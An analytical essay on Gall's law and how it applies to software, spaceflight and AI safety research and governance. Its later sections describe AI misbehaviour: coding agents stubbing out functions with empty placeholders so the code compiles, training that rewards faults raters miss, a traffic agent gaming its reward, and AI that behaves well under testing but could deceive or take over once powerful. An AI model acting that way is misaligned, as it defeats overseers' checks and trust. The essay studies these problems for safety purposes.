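# Gall's law and the design of AI safety systems and governance institutions

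## What Gall's law says and where it comes from

Gall's law is the rule of thumb that a complex system that works, whether an organisation or a machine, has evolved from a simple system that worked. John Gall, an American paediatrician, published it in 1975 in a short, largely humorous book. Programmers took it up in the 1980s and still quote it against plans to replace a working program with an ambitious new one. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to building safe AI systems and to the institutions that might govern AI. Gall never tested the rule, and several of its words are ambiguous, so the original deserves a close reading before anyone relies on it.

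### A paediatrician's book of failures

Gall (1925–2014) studied systems as a sideline. According to his obituary, the Mayo Clinic Alumni Association's *John C. Gall, Jr., M.D*, he taught at the University of Michigan Medical School, headed a state home where he described several developmental syndromes, and maintained a private practice for 38 years.

In *Systemantics*, Gall (1977) traces the book's origin to the experience of a colleague he calls Jones, who held a low-ranking research post in a small state home for disabled children, where administrators left him alone. Jones then joined a large, well-funded federal programme. Within three months his research had stopped, as had that of a dozen other specialists on the staff. Because the staff were able and the managers experienced, Gall ruled out incompetence. He concluded that the trouble lay in "systems as such" and set out to find the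 rules by which they go wrong.

After thirty publishers rejected the manuscript, Gall printed it himself in 1975 as *General Systemantics*. Quadrangle, the New York Times's book company, published the better-known edition in 1977, which has 111 pages. The second edition, published in 1986, was almost twice as long. General Systemantics Press published the third, *The Systems Bible*, in 2002, with 40 chapters.

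The copyright page of the 1977 edition classifies Gall's book under "Anecdotes, facetiae, satire", so it is fair to ask how seriously to take its claims. Gall presents them as axioms, theorems and corollaries, like a geometry textbook, but his evidence consists of stories. In one, a clinic's computer prints a bill for exactly $111.11 for each of more than 50,000 patients, and the people who stuff the envelopes notice and do nothing. Gall did not sample systems, count failures or compare rates, and in his glossary he jokingly dismisses observation and experiment as unsuitable for the subject.

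Readers still took the maxims seriously. Judge (1980), in *Why Systems Fail and Problems Sprout Anew*, went through them one by one for people who work in international organisations, with much irony but also a real complaint. Forty years later, Cusick (2020), in *Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods*, listed several as plain design rules for computer systems and noted that they came more than two decades before "agile" software methods. Agile teams first get a minimal product running, then keep it running as they add to it.

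Gall's law is numbers 15 and 16 in Gall's list of 32 axioms, and he did not call it a law. He gave the title "Rule of Thumb" to a different maxim, that one should leave a working system alone. A reviewer in the American magazine *Reason* expected that maxim to make him famous ("Systemantics", 1978). Software writers picked out Gall's law instead. Ken Orr quoted it in 1981, Grady Booch quoted it in a 1991 textbook, and others copied it from Booch.

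### Two claims and a piece of advice

Gall states the rule just after remarking that some complex systems do function. He asks how that can happen and offers a "partial and limited breakthrough". A working complex system, he writes, "is invariably found to have evolved from a simple system that worked". He adds what he calls a parallel proposition, that a complex system "designed from scratch never works and cannot be made to work". Whoever has built one must "start over, beginning with a working simple system". In the appendix he words the middle part slightly differently, writing that the failed system "cannot be patched up", and most people quote that version.

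There is a claim about history here, a claim about what designers cannot do, and some advice. They need different support.

The historical claim is that every working complex system has a simple working ancestor. This is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that a complex system with no such ancestor does not work. If "designed from scratch" just means "not evolved from a simple working system", then Gall's statement that complex systems designed from scratch never work repeats the historical claim, and citing the two as separate findings counts the same evidence twice.

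Gall also claims that nobody can patch a failed design into working order. If the historical claim is a record of what people have found so far, it implies at most that nobody has done so yet. This added claim is probably the weakest part of the rule, and Gall gives no argument for it. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, broke down at its launch in October 2013, but after about two months of intensive repairs it worked for most users. A defender could reply that the repairs amounted to starting over, but Gall offers no way to tell repairing a system from starting over.

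The advice does not follow from either claim. Suppose 100 teams design a complex system from scratch and none succeeds, while another 100 start small and two succeed. The historical claim then holds without exception, but teams that follow the advice still fail 98 times in 100. Recommending that teams start small also requires evidence that growing a system succeeds often enough to be worth attempting. A list of working systems cannot show this, because it leaves out the small systems that failed.

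Gall does not supply it either, and some of what he writes counts against it. Shortly before the rule, he warns that a simple system "may or may not work". He calls the ones that do work rare and precious, and gives examples such as the footrule, the plumb bob, and the button with its buttonhole. He admits that how a simple working system turns into a complex working one is "not known". He also prints the maxim about leaving a working system alone on the page before. Growing a system requires repeatedly changing one that works, and Gall does not try to reconcile the two pieces of advice.

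### What the words have to mean

Gall did not define "simple" or "complex". One of his postulates is that all systems are "infinitely complex" and only look simple when people attend to a few variables at a time. Taken literally, that abolishes the simple systems on which the rule depends. The rule becomes usable with something like these definitions:

- A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can predict its behaviour by studying the parts separately. A simple system has few parts, and studying them is enough.
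- A system works if it reliably does, in actual use, the job by which people have agreed to judge it.
- A system has evolved, or is a grown system, if people extended it in small steps from a working version and kept it working after each step.
- A system is designed from scratch if people planned and built it whole, with no earlier working version to extend.

Under these definitions, a programmer who starts with an empty page can still grow a program rather than design it from scratch, by getting a tiny version running on the first day and testing every addition. If a team replaces half of a working system at once, the result is neither grown nor designed from scratch. Many real projects are like this. Read strictly, the historical claim implies that they all fail, which is hard to believe, and the claim about designs from scratch does not cover them.

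"Works" is the most troublesome word in the law. Gall distinguishes the designers' stated purpose for a system from what the system does, and he doubts that anyone can evaluate very large systems. Yet when he reports on his search for exceptions, he gives the League of Nations only a "No" and the United Nations a "Hardly". "Hardly" is fair enough if the test is whether the United Nations has prevented war, but if the test is whether it has kept nearly every government in one permanent forum, it works, and Gall would need to show that it grew from something simpler.

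Of the two usual examples from software, the World Wide Web is the successful one. Around 1990 Tim Berners-Lee, at the physics laboratory CERN, built a way to fetch and display linked documents. The first version of its protocol had a single command, which requested a page from a server. The Web became complex in small steps, as forms, images, payments, video and whole applications were added, and it kept running throughout. But it started out simple only if one counts just what Berners-Lee added, because it ran on top of the internet, which was already large and complicated.

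CORBA (the Common Object Request Broker Architecture), the standard cautionary example, is a set of rules that lets programs in different languages and on different machines call one another's functions. An industry consortium wrote it as a specification and published the first version in 1991. It was complex from the start, and it never became the general way for programs to exchange data across the internet; simpler methods built on the Web did. This fits Gall's law. But companies ran CORBA for years, in telecommunications among other fields, so "never works" is true only if working means doing the ambitious job its sponsors had in mind. CORBA also had simpler predecessors, since programmers could already call functions on other machines. The contrast between CORBA and the Web suggests that a small running system has an advantage over a large specification, but these are only two cases,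 and people picked them after they knew how each had turned out.

### Why the rule is hard to refute

In his glossary, Gall says the correct method for his new science is to state the axioms first and then show that they apply universally, "with only apparent exceptions". He is mocking system-builders, but the description also fits his own law rather well.

The Space Shuttle is an obvious candidate for a counterexample to Gall's law. It was a new kind of vehicle, its designers planned it as a whole, and it carried a crew on its first flight into orbit, in 1981. A defender of the law could reply that the Shuttle had ancestors, since rockets and winged aircraft had flown for decades and NASA had tested a prototype orbiter in gliding flight in 1977. A defender could also deny that the Shuttle worked, since two of the five orbiters that flew in space were lost with everyone on board, and the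 Shuttle never became the cheap transport that its planners had promised. Both replies have some force, but replies of this kind are nearly always available. Almost any machine contains screws, springs and circuits that somebody used before, and almost any large system disappoints someone. If sharing a component with an earlier system is enough to make that system an ancestor, then nothing people could build would refute the law, and it no longer excludes anything.

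The law can be given content again, but only if people fix the standard for "works" before they look at the outcome, and count as an ancestor only an earlier version that did a similar job as a whole, not a collection of familiar parts. A more exact approach is to ask how much of a design is new and untested. For the Shuttle, one would start with the whole design and subtract the general idea of an aeroplane, the rocket technology that engineers already understood, and every sub-assembly that had passed its ground tests. One would then add a little back, because a part may behave differently in flight than in the laboratory. The remainder is the amount of design that has to be right the first time. On this reading, the law is that people can get only a limited amount of untested design right in one step, and that they tend to overestimate the limit.

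That version is falsifiable, and it seems much closer to what engineers mean when they quote Gall. It also drops the words "never" and "invariably". The limit will depend on the field. Where good theory exists, as in much of structural engineering, a designer can calculate what a programmer would have to find out by running the program. The rule becomes a warning that grows stronger with the size of the leap. Dan Hendrycks, who has applied Gall's law to AI safety, also prefers a softer wording. Gall might not have objected, since he reports the complaint of "mathematicians and engineers" that his formulation is too sweeping, and declines to commit himself "too strongly to either camp".

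### Two companion maxims

Two other maxims from the book matter as much as the law itself when people apply it to AI. The first is that a large system made by enlarging a smaller one "does not behave like the smaller system". Gall's best example is the hangar at Cape Kennedy where NASA prepared its rockets, then the largest building in the world. It was meant to protect the rockets from the weather, but according to Gall it was so big that clouds formed inside and rain fell on them. Nobody would find the rain by inspecting the walls and roof separately. It is an emergent property, which belongs to the whole and to none of the parts, and may appear only at a certain size.

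This maxim limits what we can conclude from the law. Even if a small version works, a larger one may fail in new ways. The definition of a grown system partly allows for this by requiring people to check that the system still works after every step. But the check has to be able to detect the new behaviour, and Gall holds that even total failure of a complex system can go unnoticed for a long time.

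The other maxim is that "the crucial variables are discovered by accident". Gall derives it from the claim that nobody can ordinarily predict from a complex system's structure how it will fail, and he illustrates it with a ruined Egyptian pyramid. He follows the physicist Kurt Mendelssohn, who argued that King Snofru's pyramid collapsed when it was almost finished. An earlier king, Zoser, had built a stepped tower that stood. Snofru's builders faced their tower with stone to give it smooth sloping sides, and Mendelssohn argued that at that size a stepped tower is stable but a smooth pyramid of that construction is not. If he was right, the builders learned which variable mattered only when the pyramid collapsed. Egyptologists have disputed that the collapse happened during construction, so the example is weaker than Gall makes it sound. It is also an odd example for Gall to choose, because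 Snofru had more or less followed Gall's law by changing a form that had already worked.

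## Why grown systems might work better, and the case of research software

Gall gave no reason why growing a system should work better than planning it all at once. Others have suggested reasons. Two are precise enough to check with arithmetic, but both support a narrower claim than Gall's law.

### The watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) contains a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them both. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

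Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, and he finishes nine out of ten attempts without a call. Simon concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That is somewhat too high, because his shortcut leaves out the time Hora spends on assemblies that succeed. If every step takes one unit of time, Tempus needs about 2.3 million units per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon did not want readers to take the number seriously, at least when applying the parable to biological evolution.

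Hora's advantage also depends on how often the phone rings. At one call per 1,000 parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, because he needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110. Subassemblies add steps, but they save time where interruptions are common. In software, an interruption might be a bug, a changed requirement, or the departure of the one person who understood the code.

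The parable gives Gall's law less support than it seems to. In Simon's telling, Hora "had designed" his watches to be built from subassemblies, so he planned the whole watch, including how to divide it. None of the subassemblies tells the time, so there was never a simple watch for the complex one to evolve from. The parable shows the value of stable pieces, which a planned modular design can also have. A grown system has the further advantage that every intermediate stage does a job. If the money runs out halfway, the owner has a modest working system instead of unusable parts.

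### Counting interactions

In *Navigating the challenges in creating complex data systems*, Dittmer, Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply Gall's law directly to the programs that researchers write to load data, fit a model to it and evaluate the result. They argue that most components of such a program are simple, and that the trouble comes from the number of ways they can interact. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which grows with the square of *n*, or O(*n*²). A team that adds one component at a time to a working system only has to consider how the new one interacts with those already there, a number that grows in proportion to *n*, or O(*n*). They conclude that growing a system cuts its "build complexity" from O(*n*²) to O(*n*).

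A team that builds 20 components and then switches the whole system on has 190 pairs that might go wrong at once. A team that grows the system adds one pair with the second component, two with the third, and so on up to 19 with the twentieth. These also add up to 190, so the total is the same, and O(*n*) describes only the largest single step. Dittmer and colleagues accurately write "maximal build complexity" at one point, but the shorter version is easy to misread as a saving in total work. A careful team will do more checking if it grows the system, because it has to rerun the old checks after each addition in case something broke. Rechecking every pair at every step takes 1,330 checks, which usually requires little computing power.

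The team that adds one component at a time has fewer possible causes to check when a test fails. If every test passes with 19 components and one fails with 20, the team can start with the 19 new pairwise interactions. The team that assembles all 20 at once and sees the same failure has 190 to check, probably with several faults present and some masking others.

This only works if a test catches the fault when it comes in. If the fault arrives with the fifteenth component and nobody notices until the twentieth, the team has 99 interactions to search. The fault must also depend on only a few components. If it can come from any combination of the 20, growing the system only halves the search, because half of the more than a million possible combinations include the last component. Some faults show up only in conditions that nobody can test.

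Dittmer and colleagues recommend a second remedy, good architecture, which does reduce the total number of connections. If each of the 20 components connects only to the next in line, there are 19 connections instead of 190, whether the team grows the system or builds it at once. Dittmer and colleagues accept that architecture is planning, and they recommend plans that are detailed about the next step and vague about distant ones. This is more moderate than their slogan that one should grow systems and not build them. They also argue from good practice and offer no measurements of their own to show that teams who follow the advice do better.

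### What the tests have to do

Growing a system therefore depends on the tests. Dittmer and colleagues say that tests need *alignment*, meaning that they measure what the developers care about, and a short *cycle time*, meaning that they produce results quickly and with few resources.

Suppose a small team wants a tool that measures how often an AI model refuses dangerous requests. The paper recommends building the simplest possible version of every stage straight away. The first version might send ten requests to one model, search the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and print a percentage. It would run end to end on the first day, and the team could then improve one stage at a time.

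Alignment is the harder requirement here. The tool would count an answer as a refusal if it began "I can't believe nobody has asked me this before" and then gave full instructions. To find out how often such errors occur, the team has to read perhaps 100 answers and compare its own judgments with the tool's. The team can also check properties that any correct version must have, which helps when nobody knows the right score in advance. For example, a dummy model that refuses everything must score 100%, and shuffling a stored set of answers must not change the result. These checks show that the code is correct, but not that the refusal rate is a useful indicator of danger, and Dittmer and colleagues want a separate feedback loop for that.

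If the cycle time for the full set of 5,000 requests is six hours, the team learns the effect of one or two changes a day. A sample of 20 takes about a minute and a half. But if the true refusal rate is 50%, chance will typically move the result on 20 requests by about 11 percentage points. As the paper notes, faster feedback often reduces alignment. A sensible compromise is to run the small sample after every change and the full set overnight.

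Research software also tends to fail without an error message. An overloaded server might return empty answers, and if the tool counts those as refusals, the model will look safer the more often the server fails. The paper recommends turning each assumption into a test as soon as somebody notices it, for example by making the tool stop at an empty answer. It also warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the team keeps adjusting its grading rule until it agrees with the same 100 answers, the agreement soon means very little, and the team needs fresh answers to check against.

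### TransformerLens: what survived and what did not

TransformerLens is a safety-research tool whose public history is long enough to compare with the theory. Researchers use it for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained model has learned by examining its internals. Neel Nanda created it in 2022, after leaving the AI company Anthropic and finding little open software for the purpose. He took much of the interface from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, so even the first version had a predecessor of sorts.

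TransformerLens was originally called EasyTransformer. Its central features are hooks, which let a researcher read or alter a model's internal values as it runs, and a cache that stores those values. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* describes a large early decision to write a single implementation of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and fit every supported model into it. Researchers could then run the same analysis on another model by changing the model's name, but the code became hard to read.

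TransformerLens did not grow smoothly. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer warned that code written for version 1.0 might not run under version 1.17, because developers had renamed or removed things. Some of Meyer's own changes were good examples of small steps, such as splitting a disorderly file of nearly 3,000 lines into separate files without requiring changes elsewhere. Supporting new models remained a problem. Meyer listed a few ideas, including a general wrapper around models from HuggingFace, whose library and website supply most open models, but thought it very likely that none would solve it.

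*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that the library's single implementation had become the biggest obstacle to development, because developers had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library, and any difference from the original could introduce bugs. The new core, TransformerBridge, keeps the original HuggingFace code and attaches the hooks from outside, with one adapter for each architecture. It supports 48 architectures, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families.

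The migration guide from TransformerLens gives a fairly exact list of what changed:

- The functions for running a model with hooks and a cache stayed the same, as did the configuration fields. The old hook names still work as aliases.
- The developers replaced the model code itself and the command that loads a model.
- The library no longer adjusts a model's weights on loading unless the user asks, so the same analysis can give different numbers until the user switches on a compatibility mode.
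- A few loading options disappeared, including the one for spreading a model over several devices.

The library's interface mostly grew, but its core is a replacement that developers built on a separate branch for more than a year while everybody else kept using the old one. The replacement was itself grown in stages. The funding page on Manifund describes a proof of concept, then a beta version that covered 90% of existing uses, with the official release held back until it covered the rest. Each adapter also has to pass tests that compare its output with the original model's. This is close to the spirit of Gall's law, since users had a working tool throughout. But it also shows a drawback that Gall does not mention. The decision that made the simple version convenient later held the library back, and a series of small additions would not have undone it.

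### The projects nobody hears about

TransformerLens is a convenient example partly because it survived. Libraries that a couple of people use for a month and then abandon rarely have release notes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) says that the default outcome for projects as ambitious as Bun, his own successful program, is to join "the graveyard of dead side projects".

Leaving out the failures can make the worse approach look better. Suppose 1,000 teams start with a simple system, and 50 of them end up with a working complex one. Another 20 teams design a complex system in full from the start, and 5 succeed. Of the 55 working systems, 50 (91%) grew from simple ones, which looks like strong support for Gall's law. But only 5% of the teams that started simple succeeded, compared with 25% of the teams that designed the full system from the start.

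These figures are invented, and the real ones might well favour growing. Finding out would require a list of projects with similar aims, drawn up when they started and including those that later failed. The comparison would also have to include what each project cost. A failed side project might waste a few weekends, while England's National Programme for IT in the health service had a budget that rose from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government decided to dismantle it in 2011. If 950 small failures cost less than 15 large ones, starting small could be the better choice even with the lower success rate. This is probably the best argument for the advice to start small, and it holds even if Gall's law is false.

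### NASA and SpaceX

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) comes closest to such a comparison, with data on 203 space missions, 181 by NASA and 22 by SpaceX. It classifies NASA's missions as "bespoke", meaning one-off designs, and SpaceX's as a "platform", meaning a set of shared parts and interfaces that the company reuses and improves.

| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
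| Average cost overrun | 90.0% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Average time from decision or contract to launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% (122 missions) | 39.8% (15 missions) |

The differences in cost overrun and duration are statistically significant, but the difference in schedule overrun is not. So SpaceX built faster but was about as unrealistic about its deadlines.

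The cost overruns are weaker evidence than they look. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measure NASA's from its internal estimate at the final decision to invest, but SpaceX's from its winning bid to what the customer finally paid. If a contract fixes the price, the customer's bill will hardly change even when the seller's costs do. They admit that this probably biases the results towards SpaceX, although they argue that the gap is too large for accounting to explain. Their figures for development cost are more persuasive. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, including the money for the smaller Falcon 1, and NASA estimated in 2010 that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion on the same job.

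Even so, the comparison covers only two organisations, and they differ in much more than strategy. They worked mostly in different decades and under different contracts, and NASA's missions included scientific probes as well as launches. The paper describes its own design as exploratory. It also misdates Falcon 1's first successful launch to March 2006, although its own timeline shows three failures before a success in 2008. A better test would compare small and large missions within one organisation. NASA tried many small, cheap missions in the 1990s under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper", and returned to its earlier approach after failures. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute that return to a loss of nerve, but the failures could equally suggest that small missions are not enough by themselves.

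A more basic problem for Gall's law is that a platform is not the same as a grown system. According to the paper, platforms start small but need strict design rules from the outset. One of its examples is System/360, which IBM planned as a whole family of compatible computers and announced all together in 1964. The evidence, as far as it goes, favours reusing parts and learning from repeated attempts. Dittmer and colleagues also use SpaceX as their example of growing, so the two papers partly rely on the same case.

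### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI coding agents might seem to have made much of this out of date. In May 2026, Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, but there is outside evidence that the translated program runs. Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

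Sumner considered translating Bun in stages but decided against it, because a half-translated program needs temporary code to join the two halves. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the other 1,445. At that point, he writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet", so the project did not keep the system working after each step. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the program to start, and then fixed failing tests until all of them passed on all six platforms.

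The port does not refute Gall's law, though, because it had a working ancestor, as the law requires, even if that ancestor was hardly simple by then. The agents had the old Bun to copy line by line, and a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on which language Bun was written in. The port involved an enormous amount of new code but very little new design. Bun's design had itself grown over five years from a translation of one component of an earlier tool.

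The port does weaken the advice people draw from the law. Programmers have long quoted Gall against rewriting a working program, and Sumner agrees that rewrites were historically "a terrible idea". A rewrite in one go is now practical if there are good tests and a working program to copy. Willison quotes another programmer, Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two.

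The episode also supports the warnings about feedback. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, a clear example of Goodhart's law, and he had to change their instructions. Although the developers skipped and deleted no tests, 19 known faults got through. One occurred because a line that the feature needed was inside a debugging check, and Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive. The feature worked in the developers' debugging builds but broke in some users' projects.

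A team building a new kind of safety evaluation would have no old program to copy and no test suite corrected by years of use. Agents could write both the tool and its tests in an afternoon, but if they misunderstood what the tool should measure, the tests would probably repeat the mistake. Somebody would still have to run a small version and read the answers to catch it.

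## Building safe AI from smaller safe systems, and the objection from irreparable failure

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside wrote a forum post that lists seven maxims about complex systems, six of them Gall's, and explains what each implies for AI. They quote Gall's law, including the word "invariably", and infer that researchers are more likely to succeed by making simple AI systems safe and carefully scaling them up than by trying to build from scratch a complex aligned system, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Their top priority was therefore to make the AI systems of the time safer.

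Hendrycks and Woodside were arguing against some researchers who hoped to work out in theory how a very capable AI could be safe before anybody built one. They thought that nobody could find all the holes in such a plan by thought alone. Gall's law fits their argument but supports it less than it seems to, because theorists do not usually propose to build anything from scratch and could understand a system first, as they want to, and still grow it later.

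### The argument in the textbook

In his later textbook on AI safety, Hendrycks makes the same case without naming Gall's law, and claims only that working complex systems have "usually" evolved from simpler ones. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee every failure of a complex system by studying its structure, so some failures will come to light only through trial and error.
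2. People can change a small system more easily than a large one.
3. A system that grows gradually therefore meets many of its problems while they are still easy to fix.
4. So developers should make small AI systems safe and scale them up cautiously.

The first step is well supported. Drug companies run clinical trials because even good theories of the body miss side effects. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it on Twitter in 2016 because it had started making racist comments. The second step is less certain for AI, because a small model can still be hard to understand even though it is cheaper to retrain.

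Hendrycks's only example of a small system growing into a large one is business. Companies usually start with a few people and an idea, and hardly anyone founds a multinational outright. This is true of companies that work commercially, but it doesn't show that they are safe. Lehman Brothers began as a shop in Alabama in the 1840s and grew for more than 150 years, yet it was still unsafe at the size it had reached, and its failure in 2008 deepened a world financial crisis.

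It is also unclear how far an AI model counts as a grown system. Developers do not usually make a large model by adding parts to a small one. They start a new training run with random internal values, and the model is not useful early in the run. They carry over the code, data and training methods from earlier models, along with their own experience. Later rounds of training do extend a working model, but each big increase in size is closer to building a new system from improved plans than to extending the old one.

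### What success on a small system proves

Hendrycks partly undercuts this lesson with the one just before it, which is that a safe system may stop being safe when developers scale it up. Gall's hangar, with its indoor rain, is one example. Experiments that Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2022 are a clear example from AI. They trained networks to control some of the cars in a traffic simulation and rewarded high average speed, although they wanted short journeys. A larger network learned to raise the average speed by keeping its own cars still so that the others drove faster. This made the average journey much longer, a problem that tests of a smaller network would not have revealed.

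Hendrycks and Woodside argue that if researchers cannot align a simple version of a system, they probably cannot align the complex one. This is safer than inferring from success with the simple version that they can align the complex one, because success proves much less than failure. Failure on a small system is a useful warning but not conclusive, since a small model may give dangerous medical advice merely because it knows little medicine.

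Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety method has a 30% chance of working on a large model. A method that will work passes a test on a small model 95% of the time. One that won't work still passes 80% of the time, because the dangerous behaviour has not yet emerged in the small model. A pass raises the chance that the method will work on the large model from 30% to only 34%, while a failure lowers it to 10%. The value of a pass as evidence depends mainly on how often ineffective methods also pass. If a better test cut that rate from 80% to 20%, a pass would raise the chance to 67%.

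Hendrycks accepts that the method guarantees nothing. He replies that cautious scaling is "likely our best option", because a large system is more likely to be safe if people grow it from a smaller one than if they build it in one go. That is plausible, but he compares only two ways of building the large system. Developers could also wait until they understand the small system better, or decide not to build the large one, and Gall's law gives no reason to rule out either option.

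### Building safety in early

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety has to come early, because adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible. They cite a 1984 report for the American Department of Defense, by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, for the estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development.

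NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives the figure some support, placing 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety in the stages up to architectural design. However, both figures come from aerospace (the 1984 report is called *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*), where engineers settle most of a design before the first flight. No design stage fixes an AI model's behaviour in the same way. The share of decisions made early also doesn't measure how much of the danger they account for, since one late decision, such as connecting a model to the internet, could outweigh many early ones.

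There is some tension between this advice and starting simple. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of safety added too late is the internet, many of whose early protocols lacked security features. But the internet and the Web are also favourite examples of systems that grew successfully from simple beginnings. The early omissions persisted as the internet grew. The original email protocol let a sender claim to be anyone, and decades of additional checks have not fully fixed that. Encryption for the Web went better, because engineers could add it as a separate layer in the 1990s and most sites eventually adopted it.

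The two pieces of advice are compatible if "simple" refers to what a system can do, not to how carefully people restrict it. The first version of an AI agent might have access to a single folder, log every action and stop on command. It would be simple and have its safety features from the start. Developers could then grant it more permissions one at a time. If they instead gave it access to everything and added restrictions later, they would have to revisit every function that had come to rely on unrestricted access.

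Building safety in early works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. If people discover the crucial variables by accident, as Gall holds, some of the important early decisions will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones until much later. So building safety in early should include keeping those decisions reversible.

### When nobody sees the failure

Building safe AI from smaller safe systems relies on iterative design, in which people build something, see how it fails, correct it and try again. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, does not dispute that this works well in most fields. But in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that if it also works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway. If AI does cause a catastrophe, the most likely reason is that iteration broke down, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the ways that could happen.

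He mentions two problems that people often discuss. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first very powerful system has to be right on the first try, or an AI might behave well during testing in order to deceive its developers. He spends most of the essay on less exotic ones.

Corrections can hide faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, and they soon learn to let the software fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards higher ratings, has the same flaw. The training removes faults that the raters notice and rewards answers whose faults they overlook. Similarly, Sumner's coding agents, told to make Bun compile, put in empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, so the case also shows iteration working.

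Another problem is not knowing what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, build it, confirm that it works and publish the plans, without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not reveal that danger. Having an AI suggest the right questions might not help either, because people may lack the knowledge to check its answers.

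Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, whose damage to public health took decades of large-scale use to appear. It fits his argument less well than he suggests, because the feedback came early enough to act on. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned of the wider danger the following year, but companies went on selling it for decades. Iteration failed because the people who could have acted on the feedback didn't, which is perhaps a more common problem than feedback that comes too late.

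His deepest point is about measurement, and he takes it from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe. It is harder to learn this way how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. People mostly know what they want from a bridge or an engine, but working out what they want from a very capable AI is a large part of the job.

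The argument about priorities is weaker than these examples, because it treats iteration as something that either works or fails. Iteration can also partly succeed, and the value of that depends on how the remaining faults cause harm. Suppose a system has ten serious faults, tests can detect nine of them, and each round of testing removes half of the detectable faults that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than 0.1 of the nine are left on average, but the tenth is still there. If each fault adds the same amount to the danger, testing has removed almost 90% of it, but if any single fault is enough for a catastrophe, testing has achieved very little.

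Wentworth has replied that extra iteration rarely makes the difference, because companies already fix the faults that customers can see. On his view, more research on the same process matters only if those fixes would fall just short. This is a fair challenge to researchers who do work that companies would do anyway, but it is much less convincing against research that makes hidden faults visible, which Wentworth himself favours. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, explores whether careful iteration could turn a fairly controllable AI into one that fully accepts correction, but describes trying this with a superintelligence as reckless.

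### When the first failure is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest form of the objection. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, which they call Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, After, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to do their testing in the first period, and the results must still hold in the second.

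Suppose people want to make their colleague Bob dictator of the country, and test him first by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his conduct would show little about what he would do with a real army. Similarly, an AI that cannot overpower humans has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Developers could try to fool it into thinking that it can, but then they would be testing an AI weak enough to be fooled.

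The more exact reading of Gall's law is about how much untested design has to be right the first time. In most fields, people can make that amount as small as they like by growing a system in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that small steps cannot remove one untested part of a superintelligence, which is how it behaves when it really could take over. They conclude that nobody should try to build one with present knowledge.

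Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, warns about relying on repairs. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, partly because its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its failing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. A plan to fix an AI after release has the same weakness if a fault can disable the means of fixing it.

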